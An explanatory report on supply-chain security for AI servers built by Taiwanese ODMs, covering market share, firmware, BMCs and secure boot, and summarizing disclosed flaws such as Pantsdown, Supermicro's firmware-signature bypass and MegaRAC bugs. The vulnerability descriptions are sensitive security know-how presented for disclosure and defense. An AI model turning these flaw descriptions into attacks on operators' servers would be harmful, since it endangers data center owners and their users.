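# Original design manufacturers and supply-chain security in AI hardware

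## Who designs and builds AI servers, and where security is decided

An original design manufacturer (ODM) designs and builds hardware that another company sells under its own brand or installs in its own data centers. The best-known server ODMs are the Taiwanese companies Foxconn (Hon Hai), Quanta, Wistron, Wiwynn and Inventec. They build most of the servers used to train and run large AI models, though their names seldom appear on the product.

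Many companies handle an AI server before its owner loads it with model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Supply-chain security deals with problems that arise before the weights are loaded. Someone may have altered the machine, its makers may have built it badly, or a thief may have stolen from them the information needed to attack it. A buyer's chance of noticing these problems depends largely on who designed each part and who holds the cryptographic keys for its software.

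### Makers, brands and firms that are both

An original equipment manufacturer (OEM) sells and supports hardware under its own brand. Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and Lenovo are server OEMs. A contract manufacturer, also called an electronics manufacturing services (EMS) company, builds to a design that the customer supplies. Unlike a contract manufacturer, an ODM does the engineering itself, so any flaw in a board's layout comes from the ODM's engineers rather than the customer's.

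The industry uses the terms OEM and ODM inconsistently. In one article, the trade publication Data Center Knowledge defines an OEM generally as a company that makes products or components for another company's end product, but in the data center business as one that designs, produces and sells hardware under its own name, which is nearly the opposite. Brian Mullen, who heads secure development at the firmware company AMI, suggested on Eclypsium's podcast *BTS #57* (2025) thinking of an ODM as a factory in Taiwan that builds the circuit boards, and of an OEM as a larger firm that could do some of this itself but usually contracts it out. His company sometimes drops the distinction and calls them all "OXMs".

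Hyperscalers, the companies that run data centers at very large scale, further blur the line between ODMs and contract manufacturers. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *How it works* reports that the hardware teams at Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Meta choose the processors, interconnect, cooling and power density, and their partners build to that specification. Quanta is known as an ODM, but on these jobs it works much like a contract manufacturer. How much detailed engineering the specification leaves to the factory will vary by machine.

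According to the same blog, Foxconn builds servers for Google and Amazon and assembles NVIDIA's NVL72 systems, while Inventec supplies Amazon and Google. Quanta is to assemble up to 6,000 racks of one Meta server design. Wiwynn, a Wistron spin-off, builds for Microsoft and Meta and reportedly earns more than half its revenue from Meta. Wistron itself has recently taken on more of the brands' work. *Wistron rumored to win Oracle AI server order as new customers expand* (Lee, 2026) reported that it had won HPE and Lenovo as AI server customers, and perhaps an order from Oracle. A buyer who switches from HPE to Lenovo to spread its risk may therefore still be buying servers made by the same manufacturer.

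Sources differ on how to classify Supermicro. The IEEE ComSoc blog lists it with Quanta and Foxconn, while the market research firm IDC ranks it among the branded OEMs. Supermicro calls itself a "Total IT Solutions manufacturer" and says it designs and manufactures its products in-house. These descriptions are compatible, because the company sells under its own name like an OEM and engineers and builds like an ODM. One company is therefore responsible for design, manufacturing and support, which gives a security team fewer firms to investigate but also removes a second firm that might have caught the first one's mistakes.

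### The size of the business

Direct ODM sales reached $66.8 billion, or 59.4% of the server market, in the third quarter of 2025, according to IDC's *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Increased 61% During the Third Quarter of 2025* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2025). A year earlier, they were $31.5 billion, or 45.1% of the market. IDC calls this category "ODM Direct", and Tom's Hardware's *Arm servers capture over 45 percent of data center market revenue* describes it as custom machines that hyperscalers order.

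The latest figure, for the second quarter of 2026, puts ODM Direct at $89.7 billion, or 53.9% of server market revenue (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026, *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter*). For the quarters in between, Seminara and Fernandez (2026) cover the end of 2025. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Surpasses $122 Billion in the First Quarter* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) gives the market total for early 2026, and Tom's Hardware gives the ODM share.

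| Quarter | Server market | ODM Direct | ODM Direct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | $109.4 billion | $66.3 billion | 60.6% |
| Q3 2025 | $112.4 billion | $66.8 billion | 59.4% |
| Q4 2025 | $125.3 billion | $66.6 billion | 53.2% |
| Q1 2026 | $122.6 billion | about $61.5 billion | 50.2% |
| Q2 2026 | $166.3 billion | $89.7 billion | 53.9% |

IDC says ODM Direct's share is shrinking as Dell and other brands win more AI orders. The share did fall year on year, but it rose between the first and second quarters of 2026. ODM Direct is a lower bound on what these manufacturers produce, because a server that Wistron builds for HPE counts as HPE's sale. The decline therefore does not show less reliance on ODMs. Revenue is also a poor guide to the number of machines. Stolarski and colleagues found that the average price of a server with graphics processors (GPUs) rose 43.6% in a year, to nearly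 $170,200, while shipments of these servers fell 10.8%.

### Firmware, and how a machine checks itself

Firmware is software that sits in a hardware component and runs before or beneath the operating system. When a server starts, the main processor first runs code from a memory chip on the motherboard. This code sets up the hardware and then loads the operating system. On modern machines it follows a standard called UEFI, though many people still call it the BIOS. Network cards, GPUs and storage controllers have their own firmware. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, counts threats to firmware among the most significant that AI data centers face. Firmware runs with high privileges and remains when the operating system is reinstalled or the disk is replaced, so wiping a suspect server may leave compromised firmware in place.

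The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on the server's board that lets administrators manage the machine remotely, even when the server is switched off. They reach it over a separate management network to read temperatures, turn the power on and off, and troubleshoot. The BMC can also change BIOS settings, install firmware and control how the machine boots, all independently of the main operating system. Every large data center uses BMCs, and an intruder who controls one can do much of what a technician at the rack could do.

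Secure boot is a start-up process in which each stage runs only if it carries a valid cryptographic signature. The firmware's maker computes a short fingerprint of the code, called a hash, and signs it with a private key. The machine holds the matching public key, which is used at each stage to check the next stage's signature before handing over control. No earlier stage can check the first one, so the process relies on a component that has to be assumed correct, called the root of trust. Guo and Tomlinson describe a hardware root of trust as an immutable security component, with a Trusted Platform Module (a dedicated security chip) as one example.

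A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this exact code, but the code may still be full of bugs, and the signer may have stolen the key.

Attestation lets a second party check a device's firmware remotely. The device records a hash of each piece of firmware as it loads, signs the record with a key that stays inside the device, and sends it to a verifier, which compares the hashes with a list of expected values. Those values usually come from the company that supplied the firmware, so a backdoor in its official release would pass the check. An extra component on the board that reports no measurements will not appear in the record.

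### From the chip to the data hall

The path starts with the accelerator, the chip that does most of an AI model's arithmetic. NVIDIA, the leading designer, depends on other companies to make it and lists TSMC, SPIL, Kinsus, KYEC and UMTC as its main wafer and chip partners. The designer and the fabricator can both alter the circuit, and a data center operator has almost no means of checking their work. Even people who have the full design miss accidental faults. Guo and Tomlinson note that many defective chips escape today's manufacturing tests, and a deliberately hidden fault should be harder still to catch.

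The division of labor on the board that carries the chips has been changing. For its GB200 generation, NVIDIA supplied the main board with the key components installed. According to Tom's Hardware's *JP Morgan says Nvidia is gearing up to sell entire AI servers*, the bank expected NVIDIA to go further with the next generation, Vera Rubin, and ship whole tested trays with processors, memory, network cards and cooling in place. Such trays probably make up about 90% of a server's cost. The report was unofficial. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Preparing to Sell Full AI Server Systems in 2026* (2025) reported that Wistron, when asked about the idea on its earnings call, said it continued to handle the work and saw no major impact. Wang's *Vera Rubin compute tray design unfinalized as Nvidia pushes supply diversification* reported that the tray's design was not yet final and that mass production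 of the platform was scheduled for the third quarter of 2026.

If NVIDIA does take over the tray, it will control the design, but mostly the same factories will build it; Tom's Hardware guessed Foxconn first, then Quanta and Wistron. Standard trays would give everyone the same reference to compare against, but any design mistake would reach every customer at once. The ODMs would lose most of the design work but keep the chassis, the power supplies, final assembly, and the BMC with its management software. The BMC has the widest remote powers over the machine of any component. By contrast, Amazon designs some of its servers itself, down to the motherboards and security chips, so its engineers have their own drawings to compare a delivered board against.

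Few manufacturers write their firmware from scratch, and many license it from an independent vendor such as AMI. In his interview, Mullen describes how this firmware is assembled. The chip vendor contributes code for its silicon. An open-source reference implementation of UEFI, which Intel employees largely maintain, supplies the framework. AMI adds its own code and other open-source packages, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, and the ODM or OEM then customizes the result. Any of these parties can introduce a change. AMI has about 100 active UEFI projects, each with many customers, so an error in AMI's firmware spreads across competing brands. AMI has built a tool that searches its code for projects with a known flaw and opens a repair ticket for each, but a fix reaches a server only if the manufacturer adopts it.

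Mullen says the code leaves AMI "99% done". The manufacturer still has to switch on the security features, add its own keys and put in its logo. These steps involve very little code, but they determine whether secure boot works at all and whose signature the machine will accept. He attributed a recent flaw, which let a plugged-in device attack a computer's memory before start-up, to how several manufacturers had configured their products. He also said manufacturers like to leave firmware unchanged once it works, because a bad update can stop a machine from starting, even though good security requires constant patching. Commercial pressure of this kind underlies the wider argument about ODMs and incentives.

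In the factory, workers mount the boards, load the firmware, test the machines and fit them into racks. NVIDIA says hundreds of its partners are producing Vera Rubin systems across more than 350 factories in 30 countries. Someone who controls a firmware-loading station, or the supply of one small part, could alter many machines in a single shift. Factory tests check whether servers work, so they are unlikely to catch a well-made alteration that leaves the server working. A brand or a hyperscaler can send inspectors or pull samples for comparison, but a smaller customer mostly relies on the supplier's paperwork.

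During shipping, freight handlers and warehouse staff have physical access to the servers. So does anyone able to divert a crate, alter its contents and send it on, which is known as interdiction. Tamper-evident seals help a little. A better check is to compare the machine's attestation on arrival with one recorded at the factory, if the buyer arranged for that record.

Once the racks are in the data hall, the operator's staff can change them. Hyperscalers tune firmware and drivers at this stage, according to the IEEE ComSoc blog. An operator with the source code and signing keys can replace what the factory loaded with its own build, but without them it installs whatever updates the vendor publishes.

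The supply chain continues after installation. Guo and Tomlinson write that at the scale of the newest AI data centers, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly. Spare boards keep arriving and broken ones keep leaving, some with data still in their storage. A repair technician has the same kind of access as an assembly worker. A replacement part also bypasses any acceptance test the buyer ran on the original rack, unless the buyer repeats it.

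### Three routes to harm

Deliberate tampering means changing hardware or firmware to gain access or control. Guo and Tomlinson name backdoors, theft of intellectual property and sabotage as the aims. An attacker with control beneath the operating system of a server running a model may be able to read the weights from memory, but would still have to get them out of the building unnoticed. Sabotage of a training run could be harder to notice. Chips already suffer from silent data corruption, in which a processor returns a wrong result without an error message, and this can spoil training data and calculations. Engineers might well mistake a saboteur's imitation of it for a chip fault. According to the draft, a single failed node can also set off a cascade that halts a training run of several weeks. A hidden off switch in a small fraction of machines would be a serious threat to an operator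 without good recovery software, but would do much less harm to one that saves its progress often and recomputes only the lost portion.

A careless manufacturer may ship a default password, a bug or a wrong setting without meaning any harm, and an outsider finds it later. Such a flaw can give an attacker as much access as a planted one and do as much harm to weights and training runs, but it is open to any attacker who learns of it and can reach the machine, often through the management network. Careless engineering can also do damage without an attacker, as when faulty firmware stops servers from starting. An examiner often cannot tell from the code alone whether a flaw was careless or planted, since a fixed password looks the same whether an engineer forgot it or left it there on instruction.

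Inspecting a delivered server cannot reveal a theft of data from its manufacturer, because the theft does not change the server. A thief can take board designs, firmware source code, customer records and signing keys from the ODM, but normally not model weights, because the operator loads those after installation. Stolen source code makes it easier to find flaws in servers already in use. A stolen signing key is worse, because its holder can produce altered firmware that secure boot accepts as genuine. An intruder who shuts down the factory's computers can also delay a data center by holding up deliveries, even without tampering with any servers.

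## Expert analyses of why fast-moving manufacturers create exposure

The argument that relying on ODMs creates exposure is mostly about incentives, and it holds even if everyone in the factory is honest. An ODM earns little on each server, so it has little reason to pay for work that customers do not ask for. Its products change quickly, and its customers reward on-time delivery, which is easy to check, but may never notice weak firmware. If an attacker later exploits the weakness, the data center's operator and users suffer most of the damage. Many manufacturers also build on the same licensed firmware, so one mistake can appear in many products, and a dissatisfied buyer has few other suppliers to choose from.

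Some of these premises have much better support than others. Most of the recent analyses are about AI hardware in general, so applying them to ODMs requires a further inference.

### Thin margins

ODM margins are thin. In the third quarter of 2026, Wistron earned a net profit of NT$18.4 billion on revenue of about NT$1.15 trillion, a margin of 1.6%, according to DIGITIMES's Chinese-language article *緯創3Q26營收獲利雙創高 加碼擴充AI產能* (2026). The profit figure excludes any profit belonging to outside shareholders in Wistron's subsidiaries, so the whole business probably earns slightly more.

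Lee (2026) reported in *Wiwynn raises Q2 margin as customer procurement shifts take hold* that Wiwynn's gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for parts and production, was 9.3% in the second quarter. Its operating margin, which also subtracts research, sales and administration, was 7.3%. Wiwynn therefore spent about 2% of its revenue on research, sales and administration combined, and the salaries of engineers who hunt for firmware flaws would normally come out of that 2%.

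Margin percentages can mislead, though. DIGITIMES's *台系ODM/EMS 2Q26* compares seven Taiwanese manufacturers. All seven increased their revenue from the previous quarter, but their margins moved in different directions, partly because they buy components and record revenue in different ways. For example, an ODM that earns $5,000 on a $170,000 server has a margin of 3%. If the customer buys $120,000 of the chips itself and supplies them, the ODM earns the same $5,000 for the same work, but its margin rises to 10%. Wiwynn attributed part of its margin improvement to changes in how it buys components with its customers.

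A large ODM can afford security work even on thin margins. Wistron's profit for the quarter was about $560 million. Fifty firmware security engineers, at an assumed $200,000 each, would cost $10 million a year, less than 2% of that quarter's profit. But thin margins give an ODM that is bidding against several others on price a reason to leave out whatever the customer has not specified.

### Growth, short cycles and deadlines

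ODMs are growing very fast. Wistron's revenue for the first ten months of 2026 was 99.5% higher than a year earlier (Lee, 2026, *Wistron October revenue more than doubles as AI server demand surges*). Wiwynn's third-quarter revenue rose 62.9% (Lee, 2026, *Wiwynn posts record 3Q26 revenue and profit, boosts US, Malaysia investment*). Part of this growth comes from higher server prices rather than more work, but both companies are also adding capacity, which means new production lines and new staff.

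Product cycles are harder to measure. NVIDIA aims to release a new data center platform about once a year, and manufacturers have to prepare new servers for each one. The schedule can be tight, as with Vera Rubin's unfinished tray design. ODMs do not usually publish how long they spend on a board or how much of that time goes to security testing, so NVIDIA's release schedule gives only a rough estimate of their product cycles.

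Guo and Tomlinson make the most direct link between speed and poor security, writing in their NIST draft that intense demand has shortened innovation cycles and created a "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured supply chain". They cite no evidence for this, though they do name real attacks on software supply chains, including one in December 2022 that used a malicious package to target PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. They compared AI data centers with older supercomputing systems and do not mention inspecting factories or collecting data from suppliers. They also put the supply chain outside the draft's scope and leave it to a "correlative initiative". NIST has no product to sell and its staff know the field, so the claim deserves some weight as expert judgment, though it is not based on measurement.

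*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) quotes a hardware security expert who found it "very difficult" to persuade hardware companies to put security first when it reduces performance. Fixing flaws could also delay a product's release, according to the paper. This is one unnamed person's account of the chip industry, but it is a useful comparison because chip designers such as NVIDIA have far higher margins than ODMs. If they are also reluctant to put security first, the race to release products probably matters more than thin margins.

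Short product cycles can also create security risks after the sale. The US Department of Commerce's *Assessment of the Critical Supply* (2022) reports that brands often hire different firmware developers as their products change. When an older product needs a fix, its original developer may no longer be available, so the fix may come late or never. Some devices receive only one update in their lifetime, or none. Slow updates have become more dangerous because, according to Guo and Tomlinson, the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first confirmed use by attackers has fallen sharply since 2018.

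Data center operators are also in a hurry. In July 2026, SecurityWeek covered a Lava Labs analysis that concluded companies are building AI data centers faster than they are securing them. An operator rushing to open a site is unlikely to return a shipment because of a firmware setting.

### Who pays for a flaw

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich, makes the argument in economic terms. The paper, from a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that private firms do not bear the full cost of a breach, which can also harm national security and other companies, so they will probably spend too little on preventing one.

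An ODM usually loses less from a security breach than the company running the data center. If a thief copies a model's weights through a badly configured BMC, the AI developer loses an asset that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while the ODM's direct loss may be only the cost of a firmware update.

Buyers also have trouble judging how secure a board is. IAPS notes that AI hardware is difficult for independent researchers to study because its designs are proprietary. A buyer who cannot tell which board was made more carefully has no reason to pay more for it, so the careful manufacturer may lose the order. IAPS is particularly worried about attacks that several vendors share responsibility for preventing. It names three neglected kinds: tampering with hardware before installation, smuggling model weights out of the building, and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from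 a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. Only tampering is directly a supply-chain problem, though careless firmware could make it easier to smuggle out weights.

ODMs' customers, however, can give them a strong reason to take security seriously. Wiwynn depends so heavily on Meta that losing it over a security failure would be a disaster, so if Meta writes a security requirement into the contract and checks it, Wiwynn has a strong incentive to comply. Security therefore depends heavily on what customers ask for. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a Gladstone AI report, Harris and Harris (2025) write that data center builders and operators typically take their security requirements from contracts with the users rather than from any particular set of best practices. If the same is true of ODMs, an ODM will be about as careful with each product as that product's customer requires.

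IAPS drew on interviews with and input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, a reasonable basis for a list of neglected threats. Its claim that manufacturers underinvest in security, however, is a prediction from economic theory, and interviews cannot establish how much any manufacturer spends. IAPS also wants governments to fund research and set a security standard, which is easier to defend if the market is failing on its own. To its credit, it notes that foreign hackers frequently breach even high-security government systems, where the incentives ought to be better.

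### Shared code and scarce suppliers

The premise that ODMs and brands share firmware is well supported. Like Mullen, the US Department of Commerce described both as licensing code from specialists such as AMI, Phoenix and Insyde. Buyers who choose a brand rather than an ODM may therefore still be exposed to a bug in that code.

The department's figures are less useful. It cited a 2021 survey commissioned by Microsoft, in which 80% of enterprises reported at least one firmware compromise in the previous two years. The figure is not specific to servers or ODMs, and Microsoft sells products that protect firmware. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2022) also warned of "overextended third-party suppliers with insufficient security mechanisms", but it was summarizing the same assessment, not offering a second opinion.

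Scarcity is real too, though the best evidence for it concerns chips and networking equipment. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that buyers have less leverage because relatively few vendors sell key AI hardware, which it lists as accelerator cards, network cards, data-processing units and switches. Large buyers have more choice when it comes to assembly. Meta works with Quanta, Wiwynn and Foxconn, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, and can presumably move orders between them. A small company that orders while the factories are busy probably has much less influence.

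The foundation, a think tank, based its conclusions on a review of security standards and tried to stay neutral between hardware providers. Its main finding is that the most common standards, including ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST's SP 800-53, do not fit AI training clusters well because they were written for other environments. A review of standards cannot show how suppliers respond when a buyer asks for better security. The foundation recommends vetting firmware providers and warns that an attack on the BMCs and other management systems can spread across a whole cluster.

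The supply of BMC chips is also among the most concentrated of any server part. Harris and Harris estimate that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, supplies 70% of them worldwide, and write that every NVIDIA DGX server, NVIDIA's own line of AI machines, contains an ASPEED chip. They also worry that ASPEED is starting to use processor cores based on RISC-V, an open chip standard, with very little outside security review. A flaw in the chips themselves could affect a large part of the world's servers. The management software varies more than the chips do, because ODMs, brands and firmware vendors each write or adapt their own. ASPEED is not an ODM, and its chips go into both ODM and branded servers, so its dominance is no reason to prefer a brand in general. Harris and Harris want an American-made alternative, and in the meantime they want suppliers to disclose where their BMC chips come from.

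Readers cannot check much of their evidence. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, most of whom they do not name, and in November 2024 they toured an AI data center with former special forces operators. They blacked out many passages and randomized the length of the gaps, so readers cannot tell how much is missing. One gap covers what an attacker could do with control of a BMC, and their source for it is a private communication with Seth Demsey. Withholding attack methods is sensible, and little depends on the missing text because other people have described the danger openly. Guo and Tomlinson list stolen credentials, remote access through insecure interfaces and attacks that move from the BMC to the main system. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's own security researchers found 18 flaws in BMC firmware.

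The broader claims are harder to assess. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* brought the Gladstone report to a wide audience, but its headline covers far more sites than the report's researchers can have visited. A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defense is to control the entire supply chain, from mining the minerals to installing the parts. No server on the market is likely to meet that standard, so that standard does not help a buyer choose between an ODM and a brand. Gladstone AI works on AI and national security, so it benefits if officials see the danger as urgent. Its report repeatedly offers them further recommendations on request.

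### Are ODMs less careful than brands?

No published study appears to have compared the firmware security of servers from ODMs and brands. A fair comparison would take servers of the same generation from several ODMs and several brands, count the known flaws in each machine's firmware, and record how long each supplier took to fix new ones. The Commerce Department described both groups but did not compare them.

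Counting public security notices would not settle the question either. A brand has to tell its many customers about a flaw, while a hyperscaler that finds a bug in a custom board can fix it privately with the ODM, so the count would make the more open company look worse.

Brands have good reason to do better on security. They put their names on the machines and sell support for years, so they suffer if customers lose trust in them. They can also check the ODM's work before the server ships, but they do not always act on this incentive or opportunity. The Commerce Department warned that brands may know little about the security practices of the companies that write their firmware and may be unable to enforce their own standards across many suppliers. Brands sometimes modify the firmware after receiving it, which can make it unclear who is responsible for updates.

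ODMs and brands also overlap, since ODMs such as Wistron build some of the brands' servers. Brands face the same rush to market. Supermicro and HPE use NVIDIA's reference designs to scale up quickly, according to ABI Research's *The Dynamics of AI Data Centers*, while ODMs do more custom work for hyperscalers such as Microsoft. Lenovo has begun to market itself as a kind of ODM. ABI Research's *Lenovo’s ODM+ in the Context of Increasing EU Supply Chain Sovereignty* describes a service in which Lenovo designs servers with smaller cloud companies and builds them in-house.

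The argument is weakest for hyperscalers, which buy more from ODMs than anyone else but decide much of the design themselves. If a hyperscaler fits its own security chip, as Amazon does, and has it check the firmware against its own keys, the ODM's mistakes in setting up keys matter much less. Microsoft contributes server designs to the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, so outside engineers can examine them. The project also runs OCP SAFE, a security appraisal program for components. Keysight's *Server Component Security for OCP SAFE* describes the program as covering a component from design to decommissioning, though Keysight sells testing equipment and services and so has a reason to promote the program.

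This suggests that the argument fits some buyers much better than others, though it doesn't prove that hyperscalers' servers are safer. Signature checks let buggy firmware through, and hyperscalers publish little about how often their checks catch anything. Still, a hyperscaler with its own designs, keys and inspectors may get a better machine from Quanta than it could buy from a brand. A smaller cloud company that orders an ODM's standard product and has no firmware engineers has to trust settings it cannot check. For such a company, a brand's support contract is probably worth paying for, mainly because it establishes who has to deliver the fixes.

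### The country and the company

Discussions of this subject often confuse a manufacturer's location with the quality of its work. The best-known server ODMs are Taiwanese, and many server components come from China. A careful manufacturer may operate under a government that can force it to help with spying, and a careless one may be in a friendly country. Buyers can address the risk from location by buying elsewhere, but careless work calls for better engineering and testing.

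Taiwan also raises different concerns from China, mainly that Chinese agents will infiltrate Taiwanese companies or that a conflict will stop deliveries, rather than that Taiwan's government will order a backdoor. Harris and Harris expect China to target ASPEED, but the unredacted part of their discussion describes no successful attempt. IAPS considers Chinese-made hardware especially risky but says products from elsewhere may also be susceptible.

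ODMs have been moving server production out of China for several years. In a 2023 forecast published by Evertiq, an electronics news site, TrendForce predicted where Taiwanese ODMs would mount components on server boards. Mainland China's share of this capacity would fall from 47% in 2022 to 16% in 2026, while the share of countries other than China and Taiwan would rise from 13% to 49%. The forecast covers where boards are assembled, not where their parts are made, so a board from a factory in Malaysia can still carry Chinese components.

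Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) is mainly about electricity and building permits. It warns of "backdoors" in Chinese-made components, but these are energy equipment, and its example is a news report about rogue communication devices in Chinese inverters, which convert the current from solar panels and batteries. The warning matters to data center operators because a compromised substation could shut down a data center, but it is not evidence about servers or the companies that build them. As a large buyer of computing power, Anthropic also has an interest in fast construction. It expected to use data centers of 2 and 5 gigawatts for single training runs in 2027 and 2028, and it was asking the US government to speed up approvals.

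The factory's location matters much less for careless engineering, because attackers anywhere can use a default password. Foxconn serves some customers from a plant in Wisconsin. A server built there is out of reach of a spy on a Chinese assembly line, but it will have the same bugs as servers built elsewhere if Foxconn uses the same design and firmware.

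## What laboratory examinations of server firmware have found

Security researchers have been examining server firmware for more than a decade and have found serious flaws in products from ODMs, brands and firmware suppliers. If the argument from incentives is right, work should be careless and repairs slow. The examinations can partly test this because they often reveal what the error was, which company made it and how long the fix took.

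An examiner usually buys a server or downloads its firmware from the manufacturer's website. She unpacks the firmware, converts the machine code into a readable form, and looks for mistakes. She can then test a suspected flaw on a real server or on an emulator, a program that imitates the server's hardware. A confirmed flaw normally receives a public identifier, called a CVE number, and a severity score of up to 10. Much of the published work comes from Eclypsium and Binarly, two companies that sell tools for checking firmware and so benefit from alarming results. But they publish enough technical detail for others to check their findings, and the manufacturers have confirmed most of the main ones.

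### A 2019 flaw in Quanta's servers

In early 2019, researchers disclosed a flaw called Pantsdown (CVE-2019-6260) in two BMC chips from ASPEED, the AST2400 and the AST2500. The chips contain several "bridges", connections that let the server's main processor read and write the BMC's memory without logging in. According to *Lights Out*, a talk by the head of the network security company runZero (Moore, 2026), the chips come with the bridges switched on, so a server was vulnerable unless its manufacturer shipped it with firmware that switched them off.

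The flaw, which has a severity score of 9.8, lets anyone with full control of the operating system also take over the BMC. This is a particular problem for companies that rent out whole servers, because each tenant gets full control of the operating system by default and could leave malicious code in the BMC that affects the next tenant. Many AI developers rent GPU servers this way.

Eclypsium's *Quanta Servers (Still) Vulnerable to Pantsdown* describes an examination of one server, a QuantaGrid D52B from Quanta Cloud Technology (QCT), Quanta's data center business. The researchers installed the newest firmware on QCT's website, dated April 2019, and found that the bridges were still open. They wrote an exploit that replaced part of the BMC's web server in memory and gave them full control of the BMC. They also found more than 90 known flaws in the BMC's Linux software, weak protection for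 the UEFI firmware and an outdated list of forbidden boot programs. The count of 90 may overstate the risk, because they demonstrated an attack only with Pantsdown and many flaws in a software package are unreachable in a given product.

Eclypsium told Quanta about the problem on October 7, 2021. QCT (2022) published its first notice almost eight months later, on May 30, 2022. QCT had closed the bridges by changing settings in the chip, as ASPEED recommended, and customers with a D52B could request the new firmware. Three weeks later, QCT (2022) added that its security team had discovered the issue in 2019 and had supplied firmware on request ever since, because the company does not release updates publicly. It also promised fixes for 14 models, the last in November 2022, by which time some of those customers would have waited more than three and a half years.

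QCT's explanation is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Eclypsium had downloaded the firmware it examined from QCT's public website, and the May notice described the D52B fix as newly validated. Even if QCT had a fix in 2019, a customer who had never heard of Pantsdown would not have known to ask for it. SecurityWeek reported that Supermicro, IBM, HP and Gigabyte had published advisories in 2019.

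Some of the delay comes from the flaw itself, which a fix from ASPEED alone could not have solved. John Loucaides of Eclypsium told SC Media that each development team had built the chip into its server differently and may or may not have locked the bridges for a particular model and firmware version. The manufacturer therefore has to test every model.

Large customers could get faster service. Cloudflare, which runs servers in hundreds of cities, buys from Quanta and other ODMs. Chamorro and Weekly's *Cloudflare's approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities* reports that another vendor warned Cloudflare of the flaws, and Cloudflare then asked Quanta to check the firmware on some of its machines. Only some versions were vulnerable. Cloudflare received, tested and installed a patch, and its logs showed no sign of an attack. This fits the idea that an ODM is about as careful as its customer requires,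 although Cloudflare had an interest in presenting its suppliers' response as quick.

Quanta also sold servers through other brands, according to a 2018 Gartner description quoted in Eclypsium's *QCT & Pantsdown*, so the vulnerable boards may have reached buyers who did not know the hardware came from Quanta.

These examinations are now several years old, and no one seems to have published a similar one of a current Quanta AI server. In 2026, runZero reported new flaws in eight families of management firmware. Its list includes MegaRAC, AMI's BMC software, but no Quanta products. Eviden (2025), a French server maker, names Quanta among the companies that use MegaRAC, so Quanta's absence from the list is weak evidence that its servers are safe.

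### Supermicro's three attempts at one repair

In January 2025, Supermicro published fixes for three flaws in its BMC firmware that NVIDIA's security researchers had found. Two were ordinary programming mistakes in how the BMC reads an uploaded update file. The third, CVE-2024-10237, was a design error in how it checks the file's signature.

Ivanov (2025) explains how the BMC checks new firmware in *Broken Trust*, a Binarly study. The BMC first takes the public key from the firmware it is already running. It then reads a table in the new file that lists the firmware's regions and their locations, computes a hash of the regions that count as signed, and compares the result with the signature. The check is weak because the table is part of the file being checked. Someone who alters the file can also alter the table, so that the BMC checks a genuine copy of the code and then runs different code.

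An attacker needs administrator access to the BMC to use the flaw, or has to trick an administrator into installing an altered firmware file. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025) therefore rates the severity of a later version of the flaw at 7.2 rather than 9 or 10. Once installed, however, the attacker's code stays in the BMC permanently. A dishonest worker in a warehouse or staging center, where servers often still have their initial passwords, could use the flaw to install altered firmware before delivery.

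Supermicro needed three rounds of fixes:

| Fixes published | What Supermicro changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Limited where the table's entries could point | Binarly got past it with a differently arranged table |
| September 2025 | Fixed the table's own location, but dropped the January checks on one board; also patched a similar flaw on newer boards | Binarly got past both fixes |
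| January 2026 | Required the signature to cover the table that the BMC actually uses, or limited the table to fixed regions | Binarly found no way past it |

Binarly examined a newer board, the X13SEM-F, because Supermicro advertised a hardware root of trust for its BMC. Ivanov found that the root of trust checked only the first programs to run at start-up and not the kernel, the core of the BMC's operating system. The BMC still ran the kernel after the researchers altered it. Buyers who see "root of trust" in a product description should therefore ask which stages it covers.

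Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, concludes that the January 2026 fixes solve the problem on the two boards he checked, but he has two remaining complaints. First, Supermicro still signs firmware with the same keys, although its new checks block the old, vulnerable versions. Second, on the X13SEM-F, Supermicro put the new check in the BMC's ordinary operating system rather than in the isolated environment that held the old check, so an intruder who already has full control of the BMC might be able to switch off the new check.

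The whole repair took more than a year, even though Supermicro had direct control over it. Twice, its engineers seem to have blocked only the specific attack that researchers had demonstrated and left the design unchanged. Outside researchers had to catch the mistakes each time. The incomplete fixes look like hurried work, though a saboteur inside the company could also write a fix that almost works.

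### NVIDIA's study of AMI's BMC software

The NVIDIA study that found 18 flaws in BMC firmware is older than the company's blog post about it suggests. According to *Breaking BMC* (DEF CON, 2023), the team presented the work at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2023, after finding several remotely exploitable bugs in MegaRAC while analyzing NVIDIA's own hardware.

The researchers had no source code, so they worked backward from a firmware image taken from a device. They wrote nine working exploits, and NVIDIA describes several of the design errors behind them:

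- When someone tried to log in, the BMC compared the username one character at a time and stopped at the first wrong one. Its response time therefore revealed how much of a guess was right.
- The BMC encrypted its stored passwords but kept the decryption keys next to them.
- An undocumented function let a logged-in user read and change the memory of a running program.
- Part of the login code copied incoming data into a fixed space without checking its length. An attacker could use this to run code on the BMC without a password.

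The last kind of error, called a buffer overflow, has been known for decades, and modern systems have standard defenses that make it harder to exploit, such as placing programs at unpredictable memory addresses and refusing to run code from areas meant for data. The NVIDIA team found that these defenses were missing. Any company can make an individual mistake, but it can often add these defenses by changing the settings it uses to build its software. Their absence is some of the best evidence in these studies that a supplier was putting too little effort into security. That supplier was AMI, though, so the finding applies as much to the brands that license its code as to ODMs.

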